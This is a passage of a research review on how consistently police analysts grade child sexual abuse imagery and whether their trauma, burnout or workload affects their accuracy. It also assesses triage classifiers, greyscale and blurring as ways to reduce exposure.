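The five coders in a 2017 study by Kloess and colleagues were a researcher and four employees of a British police force. The researcher had worked for more than eight years in a national police unit that investigated child sexual abuse. The police employees handled sensitive data every day, but not CSAM, although one had previously been an image analyst. Each coder worked alone, with no time limit, and marked each image as illegal or not. The software showed each coder the files in a different order, so any two coders had judged between 1,212 and 2,233 of the same images.

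Raw agreement between the ten pairs of coders was 87 to 95 per cent, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Kloess and colleagues count four pairs as reaching 0.61, although their table shows three, with a fourth at 0.60. When at least one coder in a pair judged an image illegal, both did so in only 30 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Of the 112 images that all five coders judged and at least one considered illegal, all five considered 39 illegal.

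One coder accounts for much of the disagreement. The four pairs that include her have an average kappa of 0.48, and the other six average 0.62. Comparing the coders' answers cannot show whether she was less careful than her colleagues or noticed things they missed.

The four police employees then discussed 20 images the coders had agreed on and 36 they had disagreed on. Twenty-two of the 36 disputed images were in Category C, compared with eight of the 20 agreed ones. Seventeen of the agreed images showed prepubescent children, but only nine of the disputed ones did. The hardest cases were adolescents who might have been adults and pictures that could have been innocent, such as a family photograph on a beach.

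Half of the 449,298 images that Internet Watch Foundation analysts found to be criminal in 2025 were in Category C, up from 29 per cent in 2024, according to the charity's *Severity of Images*. The share depends on which websites and data sets the analysts work through, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that offenders' behaviour has changed. The charity has also created an "exploitative" class for images that fall short of the legal definition but still raise concern about a child, which gives analysts a third option for borderline images besides "criminal" and "not criminal".

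One of the British coders said she had marked more images as illegal in one session than in the one before, and did not know why. She felt that leaving out a borderline image might be letting the child down, and thought she might have graded differently on another day. Her account is the closest the study comes to evidence that a person's state of mind affects their grading, but it is one person's recollection, and the research team did not ask anyone to code the same images twice.

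### Grading images that are clearly illegal

The team repeated the exercise with professional analysts because the 2017 coders did not grade CSAM as part of their jobs. Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021), in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, recruited five of the 10 to 12 analysts in a British police force's digital forensics unit. The head of the unit chose 100 files from closed cases to cover a range of ages and severity. The analysts graded the files separately and estimated each child's age. Data were missing for one file, which left 99.

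Agreement on severity was very high. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.91 overall, with 0.94 for Category A, 0.86 for B and 0.91 for C. Given how often the analysts used each category, this means any two of them gave the same grade about 94 per cent of the time. In the one large disagreement, four analysts chose Category A and the fifth chose C, probably because of a recording error.

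The analysts agreed less about age. The team used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gives the same estimates and close to 0 when estimates for the same image differ as much as estimates for different images. It was 0.63 (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 0.75) when the exact ages had to match, and 0.73 (0.66 to 0.79) when the calculation ignored steady differences between people, such as one analyst always guessing two years higher than another. Analysts did differ in this way, with one's estimates averaging 4.1 years and another's 7.7. For a typical image, the highest and lowest estimates were four or five years apart.

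The analysts said they don't normally estimate ages and only decide whether someone is under 18. A disagreement over whether a child is four or eight does not affect the grade, but it could affect a case in England, where the court report describes the victim's apparent age in the example images.

The two groups had different tasks, so the difference between their kappas, around 0.5 and 0.91, does not show that experience improves agreement. None of the five analysts estimated any age above 16, and all five put all 99 images in Category A, B or C. They never had to separate legal images from illegal ones, which is where the 2017 coders disagreed. The kappa of 0.91 therefore measures agreement on how serious an image is once it is clearly illegal. Kloess and colleagues recommend that later studies include borderline images and legal pornography.

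The interviews suggest that agreement on those would have been lower. Each analyst talked through 24 of the images and described the kinds of cases they found difficult in their work. Like the 2017 coders, they struggled with older adolescents and the lower edge of Category C. They also found the line between A and B unclear, and were less confident with boys and children who were not white. One thought this was because most of the children they saw were white girls. All five said that when in doubt they chose the less serious grade, since a jury would probably have doubts too. One said they could also mark an image as borderline for other reviewers to look at again.

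### Agreement when nobody knows the answer

Under the rule about doubt, analysts can agree and still be wrong. If Marta and her colleague each suspect that a 16-year-old in a picture is a child but leave the image out because they cannot be sure, they agree on the wrong answer. Misleading file names could have the same effect, since some of the 2017 coders used names that suggested a young person as a clue.

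Disagreement is more informative because it sets a minimum error rate. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. The 2017 pairs disagreed on 5 to 13 per cent of images, so their average error rate was at least 2.5 to 6.5 per cent. It could have been higher, because both coders in a pair could have made the same mistake on other images.

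The grades in the national database cannot be used to check whether analysts are right, because they too come from agreement between reviewers. A person's age is a fact even if no analyst knows it, but the boundary of Category C is partly a matter of judgment, and the closest thing to a right answer there is what a court would decide.

Researchers can test judgments of age when they know the real ages of the people pictured. In a 2009 experiment described by Kloess and colleagues, Cattaneo and others showed doctors and lay people photographs of adult performers from legal pornographic websites. Both groups were poor at judging whether the women were adults, and the doctors did no better than the lay people. Everyone pictured was an adult, so the experiment could show whether people mistake adults for children, but not whether they miss victims by mistaking children for adults.

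### A Dutch experiment with blind and visible votes

Some organisations let reviewers see how colleagues have already labelled an image, and others hide those labels. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) reports an experiment with the Dutch National Police that compared the two practices. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rottier, 2025), a master's thesis, reports the same experiment in more detail, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

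The police selected 2,031 images and videos that already had one vote. Two reviewers who do this work every day labelled each item as CSAM, animal pornography or other. In the blind phase, they judged 1,000 items without seeing the earlier votes. In the second phase, they judged 1,031 different items, took turns to vote second and third, and could see the earlier votes in a tab on their screens.

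| | Blind | Earlier votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged | 1,000 | 1,031 |
| Records analysed | 1,140 | 1,373 |
| Raw agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Kappa, all files | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Kappa, images only | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Kappa, videos only | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Share labelled "other" (average of both reviewers) | 14.5% | 7.0% |

The police system groups near-identical files for review and then lists them separately, so there are more records than items, and one decision can count several times.

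The gain in agreement was almost entirely in still images. Analysts agreed more on videos even in the blind phase, probably because videos contain more clues.

Part of the gain may have come from easier items. Nearly all the disagreements in both phases were over whether something was CSAM or "other", and the second phase had only half as many "other" labels. If reviewers had disputed those labels as often as in the blind phase, raw agreement would have been about 95 per cent, so easier material could explain more than half of the improvement. This estimate could be wrong, because seeing a vote for CSAM may have persuaded some reviewers not to choose "other". If so, the visible votes caused the drop in "other" labels. Assigning items to the two phases at random would have largely solved this problem, but Rottier explains that the police system and the time available ruled out random ordering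 in the second phase.

### Better information or conformity

Seeing a colleague's vote could help a reviewer classify an image correctly. Dutch case law allows police to treat a whole series of connected images as CSAM if some of them clearly are, even when a particular image would be legal by itself. When the two reviewers went back over 49 disputed items, the most common reason for disagreement was recognising a series (22 mentions), followed by age (20). A reviewer who has seen the rest of a series has relevant information that the other lacks. The other can learn some of it from seeing the vote, but sees only the label and not the reason for it. In Britain the same influence would be an error, because graders there have to judge each image on its own.

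The other explanation for the higher agreement is conformity. Rottier and colleagues warn that reviewers may "follow the leader", which would hide remaining doubts. One of the two reviewers admitted looking at other people's answers in doubtful cases. This reviewer said they were more willing to follow someone they knew and trusted than a newcomer, but would not adopt a label they could not defend in court.

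In 76 of the 1,373 records (5.5 per cent), the two reviewers agreed with each other but not with the first vote, which they could both see. This is some evidence against simple copying, though whoever voted last may still have copied the other reviewer. Agreement was 98.0 per cent when reviewer A voted last and 96.2 per cent when reviewer B did (p = 0.042), and Rottier and colleagues suggest that A was a little more open to influence. But A and B voted last on different items, and counting near-identical files separately makes the p-value too small. There were 13 disagreements when A voted last and 27 when B did, so a few repeated files could account for the difference.

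Shared information and conformity would both raise agreement, so agreement rates cannot separate the two explanations. Shared information should reduce mistakes, while conformity spreads them. One test would be to plant some false earlier votes on images whose status is certain, outside any live case, and count how often reviewers follow them.

The difference between disagreement and error also affects how useful a third reviewer is. In the visible phase, all three votes matched in 91.6 per cent of records. Rottier and colleagues treat the remaining 8.4 per cent as false positives, meaning legal images wrongly labelled as CSAM. But nobody knows which of the conflicting votes were wrong, and some of these records may have been CSAM that one person missed. The two reviewers had already disagreed in 2.9 per cent of records, so the remaining vote exposed a new conflict in only 5.5 per cent.

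### What examiners know about a case

Examiners usually know much more about a case than earlier votes. They may know what the suspect is accused of or what else was on the device. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, tested how such information affects the search for evidence. According to a summary by Bowers (2021) in *Forensics*, the 53 examiners they studied found more or less evidence on a hard drive depending on what they had been told. The examiners were also inconsistent with each other. The Justice Gap quotes Sunde and Dror's call for "serious and urgent" quality assurance to stop mistakes from carrying over into the rest of an investigation.

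Finding traces on a drive is a different task from grading an image, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be on Categories A to C, but it makes such an effect more likely. The 2017 coders knew their images came from a convicted offender, and Kloess and colleagues think this may have influenced them. One analyst in the 2021 study said they had to forget why they were looking at the images and what else they had seen in the case, which was sometimes difficult.

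The order of viewing may also affect analysts' judgments. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) point out that people can reach different decisions when the same information is presented in a different order. An ambiguous photograph may look worse to someone who has just viewed 200 Category A images than to someone who sees it first. The 2017 coders each saw the files in a different order, so some of their disagreement could have come from the order rather than from differences between the coders.

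### Distress, fatigue and experience

The two British studies and the Dutch experiment did not measure reviewers' distress or fatigue. Both British papers report length of service: six to 13 years for the four police employees, and three and a half to 12 years as an analyst for the 2021 group. They do not test whether it affected agreement, and five people would have been too few for a useful test. The Dutch police chose two reviewers with similar experience. Analysts' feelings have been studied separately, even where the researchers overlap. Kloess co-authored Strickland and colleagues' interview study of the personal effects of the work.

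Adding a symptom questionnaire to these studies would not have helped much. If 20 to 30 per cent of investigators have serious symptoms, as in the surveys that Lundmark and colleagues reviewed, a group of five would contain one or two of them. Any difference between them and the rest of the group could reflect individual differences unrelated to their symptoms.

Participants in the 2017 focus groups said that experience and resilience to the material could affect their performance, particularly at times of stress. All four police employees had used the project's monthly sessions with a psychologist and counsellor, so their results may not be typical of people without such support.

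Volume may be a more immediate threat to accuracy. One of the Dutch reviewers said they had reviewed 120,000 images the previous day and had probably missed something. Over an eight-hour day, that is more than four images a second. Kloess and colleagues removed time limits to imitate real conditions, but this account suggests that real conditions can include severe time pressure.

### A study that would connect the two

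To find out whether distress impairs grading, researchers would need to measure both repeatedly in the same people. They could recruit about 100 analysts from several police forces and follow them for a year. Each month, the analysts would answer short questionnaires about trauma symptoms, sleep and fatigue, and grade about 30 test images mixed into their normal queue, without seeing any earlier votes or case details.

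The test images would be of three kinds:

- **Images of identified victims** whose age at the time police know, which would reveal how often analysts miss a child.
- **Legal images of adults** with documented ages, which would reveal how often they mistake an adult for a child.
- **Images that the same analyst graded months earlier**, which would show whether their own threshold moves, as the 2017 coder suspected hers had.

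Studies need to count missed abuse and false alarms separately because distress could raise one and lower the other. An analyst who avoids looking closely might miss more abuse, while one who has become constantly alert to danger might see abuse in innocent pictures. A single error rate could stay level if one kind of error rose as the other fell.

The most useful comparison would be between months when an analyst's symptoms are milder and months when they are worse. Comparing each analyst with herself removes most of the differences in eyesight, training and general ability that would complicate a comparison between colleagues. Busy months could still raise both symptoms and mistakes, so researchers would have to record how many images each analyst viewed and how long she spent on them. They should also check whether symptoms come before or after errors, because an analyst may become distressed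 when she learns that she missed a victim.

The study would have to be much larger than those done so far. Suppose that analysts without serious symptoms get 5 per cent of the test images wrong and analysts with them get 7 per cent wrong. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of gradings needed from each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

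The 2021 study had fewer than 500 gradings. One hundred analysts grading 30 images a month for a year would produce 36,000, of which at least 7,000 should come from people with serious symptoms. The extra gradings are needed because the formula treats each one as independent, whereas one careless analyst makes hundreds of related mistakes.

Keeping answers confidential would be harder than the statistical analysis. An outside body would have to hold the key that links names to answers, and managers would see only group results. The researchers would also need a rule for serious mistakes, such as an analyst overlooking children in the material. They could send that analyst's recent cases for a second review without revealing any questionnaire answers, though in a small unit even this could identify the analyst. To limit the healthy worker effect, they should keep sending questionnaires to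 analysts who leave during the year.

Police may already hold the data for a cheaper first test of whether distressed analysts grade material differently from their colleagues. When several reviewers vote on the same file, the records can show how often each analyst's grade differs from the grade the others later settle on. A third party could compare those rates with analysts' answers to a confidential symptom survey, without anyone viewing an extra image. The comparison would work only where reviewers voted without seeing each other's grades, and it would measure disagreement, not error. It would still be the first direct evidence on the question.

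## Does traumatic stress impair judgment? Evidence from child protection and emergency work

A limited search of PubMed, including a separate search of papers from June 2024 onwards, found no study linking trauma symptoms or burnout to measured work quality in people who view CSAM. Such a study could exist elsewhere, for instance in an unpublished police report. But Lundmark and colleagues screened 739 records for their review in September 2024 and included no such study either. Their search terms covered these workers and their exposure to the material, and any study that compared symptoms with errors would have met their requirement to address wellbeing.

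*Protecting the Protectors*, the survey of 661 British investigators, included an attention check to screen out careless answers. Of the 847 people who otherwise qualified, 186 (22 per cent) failed it and were excluded from the analysis. Comparing their symptoms with those of the people who passed would be a crude test of whether distressed investigators pay less attention, though people also fail such checks because they are in a hurry. The paper says that mental health problems can interfere with work, but it cites other research for this and did not test it.

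The nearest experiments tested professionals who do not view CSAM.

### Child protection workers and the risk to a child

Child protection workers also have to decide from incomplete evidence, using official categories, whether a child is in danger. For *The influence of clinicians’ previous trauma exposure on their assessment*, Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues (2010) recruited 96 of these workers from 12 offices. Each worker interviewed two actors for 15 minutes each. One played the mother of a baby whose daycare had reported marks on the child, and the other the mother of an older child who had told a school about physical abuse. The team varied whether each mother was confrontational. After each interview, the workers filled in the risk assessment forms they normally used at work in Ontario.

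Before the interviews, the workers completed the Impact of Event Scale–Revised, a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. Thirty of them (about 32 per cent) had high or severe scores. Workers with more symptoms were less likely to conclude that a child was at risk.

Regehr and LeBlanc (2017), in *PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers*, review this experiment alongside three others and give the result as t = 4.116, where t measures the gap between two groups' averages relative to chance variation. Assuming one judgment per worker, which fits the p-values they report for this form, t converts to a correlation:

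r = t / √(t² + n − 2) = 4.116 / √(16.9 + 94) ≈ 0.39

The correlation of .39 has a 95 per cent interval of about .21 to .55. If half of all the workers judged the child to be at risk, a correlation of .39 would mean that about a third of the more distressed half did so, compared with two thirds of the less distressed half.

The link appeared on only one form, a safety assessment that ends in a finding of safe or unsafe. On another, the Ontario Risk Assessment Measure, workers who had experienced more traumatic incidents on the job gave lower ratings. *Assessing Children's Risk of Abuse* (Regehr, Shlonsky and colleagues, 2009), a conference abstract apparently about the same experiment, reports that symptoms were "not generally associated" with perceived risk. Testing several forms against several measures of stress makes false positives more likely. But chance would produce a t-value this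 large only about once in 10,000 tests, so the result is probably not a fluke, though it may be specific to one kind of yes-or-no question.

The experiment was only partly randomised. The team controlled how the mothers behaved but could not assign trauma symptoms to workers, so something else about the distressed workers may explain their ratings. For example, *Experience Effects on Risk Assessments* suggests that handling serious cases every day may make each one look less severe. Those cases could also cause symptoms, in which case symptoms would accompany lower ratings even if they had no effect on judgment. Age and education are less likely explanations because neither was related to the ratings.

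A lower rating may also be correct. According to the 2009 abstract, the team wrote both cases to represent moderate risk. For one case, 70 per cent of workers chose the intended rating on one form but only 40 per cent on the other. If a worker tends to overestimate risk, symptoms that lower her ratings could make her more accurate. The experiment is therefore evidence that distressed workers have a higher threshold for raising the alarm, not that they are worse at telling dangerous homes from safe ones.

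Anxiety during the interview had the opposite association. Workers who felt more anxious straight after the first interview were slightly more likely to find the child at risk (p = .048, equivalent to a correlation of about .20). Workers with more trauma symptoms also tended to become more anxious (r = .31), which should have raised their risk ratings, but they still found less risk overall. Lasting symptoms and momentary stress may therefore shift judgment in different directions, and a study that measured only "stress" could miss both effects.

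If the result carried over to CSAM, analysts with more symptoms would leave out more borderline images. The British analysts' habit of choosing the less serious grade when in doubt would push their decisions the same way. But over 60 per cent of the child protection workers had received threats at work, so a hostile parent might frighten them into ending their questions early, whereas an analyst looking at a file has nobody to confront.

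### Social workers and suicide risk

The Toronto researchers later found a similar pattern in judgments of suicide risk. In *Suicide Risk Assessments*, Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues (2015) asked 34 experienced social workers and 37 final-year students to interview two actors playing suicidal patients, a young woman in a sudden crisis and a depressed middle-aged woman. The participants decided whether each patient needed to go to hospital and then rated her on three standard scales.

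Participants with more trauma symptoms tended to give lower suicide-risk ratings. The correlation was significant for three of the six ratings (−.24, −.25 and −.32) and between 0 and −.11 for the other three. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in that rating, and with 71 participants its 95 per cent confidence interval is −.51 to −.09.

The effect of trauma symptoms on the decision to send a patient to hospital is less clear. The paper's summary lists symptoms among the influences on this decision, but in the analysis only the ratings and, for the younger patient, the participant's age were related to it. Symptoms might have affected the decision indirectly by lowering the ratings, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest indirect effect.

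The participants also disagreed widely for reasons unrelated to distress. Thirty per cent wanted to send the younger patient to hospital, and 63 per cent wanted to send the older one. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 42 per cent of psychiatrists and 78 per cent of nurses gave significantly different ratings when they judged the same case twice. With judgments this inconsistent, an effect of symptoms would be hard to notice in any one person's work, although it could still matter across thousands of decisions.

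The actors revealed information only when participants asked for it. Regehr and colleagues suggest that distressed participants may have asked fewer questions about suicidal thoughts, missed clues, or tolerated more risk. If they asked fewer questions, their ratings could have been reasonable given what they had heard, and the problem would be how they gathered information. The two experiments support each other, but they share lead researchers, a symptom questionnaire and a method, so a replication by another team would be more informative than a third experiment by the same team.

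### Police recruits, paramedics and emergency call handlers

The other three experiments that Regehr and LeBlanc review tested emergency workers on tasks closer to their training. Police recruits responded to a filmed domestic dispute in a firearms simulator. Paramedics treated a mannequin with chest pain in a mock ambulance, once in calm and once with loud alarms and a distressed relative challenging them. Police call handlers took a routine emergency call and then an upsetting one, and did short mental tests after each.

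| Group | Number of people | Share with severe symptoms | Correlation between symptoms and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police recruits | 84 | 19% | .06 with expert ratings (95% interval −.16 to .27) |
| Paramedics | 22 | 50% | .30 or more in size, but not significant |
| Police call handlers | 113 | 31% | .21 with errors on one test after the upsetting call (.02 to .38) |

The result for the recruits is the most informative, because it makes a large harmful effect of symptoms unlikely. But the recruits were still in training, and most had been in the police for only a few weeks, so they may not resemble investigators with ten years' exposure. The paramedic study had little chance of finding an effect, because with 22 people a correlation has to reach about .42 to be significant.

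The call handlers' result is fragile. It comes from unpublished data on one test, which required them to spell out letters in the police alphabet ("alpha" for A). They did four tests after each call, making eight comparisons. If these were independent and symptoms had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three.

Regehr and LeBlanc conclude that PTSD symptoms do not directly impair overall performance on highly trained tasks, but may affect judgments of risk. In CSAM work, putting a clear image in Category A, B or C is a practised task on which experienced analysts rarely disagree. Deciding whether an older adolescent is under 18, or whether a family photograph is indecent, is much more like judging the risk to a child. If the distinction holds for CSAM work, symptoms would mainly affect decisions about borderline images, and a test using only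 clear images would miss the effect.

Pressure in the moment did affect performance. In the stressful scenario, the paramedics received lower overall ratings and then wrote down more things that had not happened, although they left out no more than usual. The call handlers were slower and less accurate on the hardest mental test after the upsetting call. Marlatte, Di Nota and Andersen (2025), in *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance*, have since studied short-term stress in 57 police officers by recording their heart rates during simulated calls. The paramedics' false entries are a concern for examiners who describe images for court, sometimes straight after viewing them, but unlike paramedics, examiners can look at the file again.

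### Burnout and measured performance

Research on burnout and performance covers far more people, mostly in other occupations. A meta-analysis of 45 studies found that performance correlated at −.17 with exhaustion, −.16 with depersonalisation and −.23 with feeling ineffective. These effects are small. A correlation of −.17 means about 45 per cent of the more exhausted half of a workforce would perform above average, compared with 55 per cent of the less exhausted half.

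The studies measured performance in different ways, and the type of measure made no significant difference to the results. This is mildly reassuring about self-ratings, but "objective" performance is often defined loosely. An earlier review found only 16 studies of burnout and objective performance, and it counted supervisors' reports as objective.

*How job demands, resources, and burnout predict objective performance* used better data. The researchers gave 176 staff at a temporary employment agency a burnout questionnaire, then compared the answers with how close their 71 teams came to their sales targets over the next three months. Cynicism helped to explain sales, but exhaustion did not. If the same is true of investigators, managers should worry more about examiners who no longer care about their cases than about tired ones. But sales depend on effort and persuasion, while grading depends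 more on attention, so exhaustion could affect examiners' performance more.

In the suicide experiment, Regehr and colleagues found no significant link between burnout and ratings of risk. But exhaustion correlated with one rating of the older patient at −.23, almost the same as the −.24 for trauma symptoms on the same scale. Only the second correlation was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that trauma symptoms affect judgment while burnout does not.

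Poor results can also cause distress, which would produce the same correlation as distress causing poor results. In *Protecting the Protectors*, feeling successful and supported had a much stronger link with mental health than exposure to CSAM did.

### Four routes from distress to worse work

Distress could make an investigator's work worse in at least four ways. For each, there is better evidence that distressed investigators are affected than that their work suffers.

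| Route | Likely damage to the work | Evidence that investigators are affected | Evidence that the work suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion and lost concentration | Overlooked details, slower grading | Fairly strong, but from self-reports | Weak and indirect |
| Avoiding the material | Missed sounds or scenes | Moderate | Weak, from other professions |
| Distrust | Innocent images graded as illegal | Fairly strong for life outside work | Very weak, and partly contradictory |
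| Loss of experienced staff | Slower units, lost knowledge of cases | Moderate for wanting to leave | Almost none |

*Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* (Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues, 2020) reports intrusive images or thoughts in 19 of the 22 English police staff interviewed. An examiner who keeps remembering an earlier file has less attention for the next one, and examiners with probable PTSD report much more trouble concentrating. Laboratory research gives some support to this link. According to Regehr and LeBlanc, a meta-analysis found mild to moderate memory problems in people with PTSD, even for emotionally neutral information, although most still score in the normal range on standard tests of mental ability.

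The memory problems were worse for words than for pictures. Investigators who have to follow a long chat log may therefore be more at risk than image graders, who have the evidence in front of them. However, *Crime scene examiners' mental health*, a 2026 review, cites research in which traumatic images impaired generalisation learning, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. Graders need this ability when they apply a legal category to an image unlike any they have seen. None of this research measured grading errors, so it provides only indirect evidence that traumatic images impair grading.

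Two of the people Denk-Florea and colleagues interviewed said they sometimes looked away from the material or wanted to. Common habits such as turning the sound off may be precautions rather than signs of distress. If distressed social workers did ask fewer questions, that would be avoidance with measurable consequences. The equivalent for an examiner would be skipping through a video and missing a voice or a second child. Viewing software could record how much of each file an examiner played, which would test for avoidance more directly than asking examiners about it.

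In *Practices and Policies Around Wellness*, investigators reported being more alert to possible abusers among the people they know, and five of Denk-Florea and colleagues' interviewees described protectiveness and mild paranoia. Perez and colleagues found a strong correlation between symptoms and distrust of people in general. Someone who expects abuse everywhere might see it in an innocent beach photograph. Regehr and LeBlanc cite research that makes this plausible, which found that anxious people more often read ambiguous faces as threatening and that anxious police officers are more inclined to shoot.

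In the child protection and suicide experiments, however, people with more lasting symptoms saw less danger. The researchers did not measure distrust, so a distrustful person with few other symptoms might still overestimate risk. An organisation that expected distressed staff to raise too many false alarms could check only the images they marked as illegal, and would then miss any abuse they had passed over.

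**Loss of experienced staff.** Investigators with more symptoms are more inclined to leave, but it is uncertain whether experience improves grading, so the effect of their departure on grading is also uncertain. In the suicide experiment, students were less likely than experienced social workers to want the younger patient in hospital, but there was no correct answer against which to compare the two groups' judgment.

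Experience probably matters more for the rest of the job. An analyst with years in a unit may recognise a victim or a series of images that a newcomer would treat as unrelated. Each time someone leaves, another person also has to go through the early period, when the people Denk-Florea and colleagues interviewed remembered reacting most strongly to the material.

### Keeping up standards at personal cost

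Distress plausibly does little harm to the work, at least for a while, partly because staff can become emotionally detached. *Crime scene examiners' mental health* describes staff who need this detachment to keep functioning, and one investigator told Denk-Florea and colleagues that his strong reactions had almost disappeared after a few weeks. An examiner who is not fighting nausea can give more attention to what an image shows.

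Detachment could steady an examiner who is grading an obvious case, but it could also make a doubtful image look harmless. Regehr and LeBlanc suggest that child protection workers with many symptoms may have become inured to tragedy, which would explain why they saw less risk. Two participants in Denk-Florea and colleagues' study worried that becoming desensitised might change their sense of right and wrong.

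People can also compensate by working harder. According to research that Regehr and colleagues cite to explain their burnout results, exhaustion is the part of burnout associated with poorer mental control, but people who are aware of the problem can overcome it by changing how they work. This may help explain why the correlations between burnout and performance are so small.

Suppose Marta, the invented examiner, normally grades 60 borderline images an hour and finishes a batch of 240 in four hours. During a bad month she no longer trusts her first impression and checks many images twice, which slows her to 45 an hour. The same batch now takes five hours and 20 minutes, and she makes up the time by skipping lunch and staying late. Her grades are as accurate as before and she finishes as many batches, but she has less time to recover, which may make the following month worse.

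This strategy depends on Marta having spare time and knowing that her concentration has slipped. But many investigators work under targets and backlogs, and some experienced analysts say they can no longer tell whether the work affects them. If a deadline takes away her extra 80 minutes, she must either grade faster or leave images ungraded. Errors might then appear suddenly, after months in which her symptoms had no visible effect on her work.

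Compensation would also make the harm hard to detect in a study that counted only mistakes. Researchers would need to record how long people spent on each image and how many extra hours they worked, because those figures should change first.

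## Reducing exposure without losing accuracy

An examiner who gets through a bad month by working longer hours needs to view fewer images or have more time to recover. Agencies can try to provide both, but hiding part of an image or moving an experienced examiner to other work could make the grading less accurate. None of the 33 studies that Lundmark and colleagues reviewed tested a protective measure, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys of investigators and from experiments on content moderation, in which people check posts for online platforms.

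### What American agencies provide

For *Practices and Policies Around Wellness*, the New Hampshire team interviewed the commanders of 54 of the 61 ICAC task forces by telephone in late 2020. The team also asked the same questions online, and 155 investigators at affiliated agencies, which get no direct federal money for this work, had answered by February 2021.

| Measure | Task forces | Affiliated agencies | All |
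|---|---|---|---|
| Some preparation before first exposure | 85% | 48% | 57% |
| Staff may opt out after seeing some material | 87% | 64% | 70% |
| Daily chances to debrief with colleagues | 96% | 32% | 48% |
| Transfer out with no questions or penalty | 69% | 18% | 31% |
| Sessions on reactions to CSAM, led by a mental health professional | 56% | 19% | 29% |
| Check on people who have left the post | 33% | 8% | 14% |
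| Rotation or time limits | 17% | 11% | 12% |

Only 9 per cent of all respondents said that staff had mental health tests or screening before starting. Preparation usually means a talk about the effects of the work and the support available. Fewer than half of the agencies that prepare people show them examples.

The figures for affiliated agencies may be too high, because commanders chose whom to invite and probably thought of colleagues they knew well. Investigators also describe less support than these respondents do. In the New Hampshire survey of 500, 20 per cent said their agency offered daily chances to debrief, compared with 48 per cent here. Only 17 per cent said it gave regular updates about cases that ended well, compared with 42 per cent here. Commanders may be counting policies that staff have never heard of or have no time to use.

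### Matching known files and sorting new ones

Matching seized files against a database of known ones protects staff most completely, but a wrong grade in the database carries over into every later case involving that file. Britain's rule that three forces must agree on a grade is a strong safeguard against slips. If each of three reviewers had an independent 5 per cent chance of misgrading an image, all three would do so about once in 8,000 images. The rule is weaker for borderline images, because if 40 per cent of reviewers would misjudge a particular image, all three will do so about one time in 16, and more often if they can see each other's grades.

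Police can use a classifier to estimate how likely each new image is to show abuse, and examiners can then view only those above some threshold. Suppose a computer holds 100,000 unknown images, 2,000 of them illegal, and the classifier flags 95 per cent of the illegal images and 5 per cent of the legal ones. The examiner then has 6,800 images to view, of which 1,900 are illegal and 4,900 are legal. She views 93 per cent fewer images but still sees 95 per cent of the abuse, which now makes up 28 per cent of her queue instead of 2 per cent.

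This kind of triage mainly reduces workload, which may help a great deal because many investigators blame their workload more than the images for their stress. But the relief may not last. The New Hampshire team cites an estimate that police were flagging nearly a million images and videos a month in 2017, and that the number was growing by 51 per cent a year. At that rate the volume doubles every 20 months, so if a tool halved the amount investigators had to view, growth would cancel the reduction within two years.

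In the example, accuracy suffers because Marta never sees 100 illegal images, one of which might show a child who is still in danger. A unit can look for such misses by viewing a random sample of the unflagged images, but the sample has to be large. If 100 of the 93,200 unflagged images are illegal, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about a third of the time, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none about 4 per cent of the time.

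Units that rely on a developer's accuracy figures may find the classifier less accurate than they expected. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis of a toxic-comment classifier that had scored 0.95, meaning it had a 95% chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The score fell to 0.73 after the reanalysis accounted for people labelling the same comment differently on different occasions. Labels for borderline CSAM are also inconsistent, so the same problem could arise there.

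Mihalache and Szostak (2025) point out in *Wellbeing-Centered UX* that content moderation software increasingly handles the clear cases and leaves the ambiguous ones to people. In CSAM work, the ambiguous cases would be images of older adolescents and those at the lower edge of Category C, on which British coders often disagreed. An examiner's error rate could therefore rise after her unit introduces triage, even if she judges each kind of image as well as before. If she sees the classifier's grade before choosing her own, she is in much the same position as the Dutch reviewers who could see earlier votes, so her agreement would be weak evidence that the classifier was right.

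### Blurred and grey images

Blurring or greying an image gives the examiner less visual information to judge it by. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) studied reviewers working on live content at Google, recording their mood before and after the change, the quality of their reviews and the time they took. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) report in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* that reviewers who saw images in grey, and could switch back to colour, felt more positive and still caught the most violent images, but that blurring irritated them.

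Greyscale is probably the cheapest measure for police to try, but spotting the most violent images is an easy test of whether examiners stay accurate without colour. Colour could matter to examiners trying to match a room or a school uniform, so they would need to be able to restore it.

Das and colleagues tested blurring on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker sorted nine images, some of them cartoons, as sexual, violent or gory, or safe. The team compared five kinds of blur with no blur and asked whether the workers would feel drained, burned out or frustrated by such a job.

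| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel "emotionally drained" |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | n/a | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Strong blur, slider to adjust it | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal a small area | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal a small area | +0.4 points | 18% |

Fixed blur made the work less draining but much less accurate. Das and colleagues recommend the hover design, which maintained accuracy and significantly lowered an overall exhaustion score. No design took significantly longer than the others.

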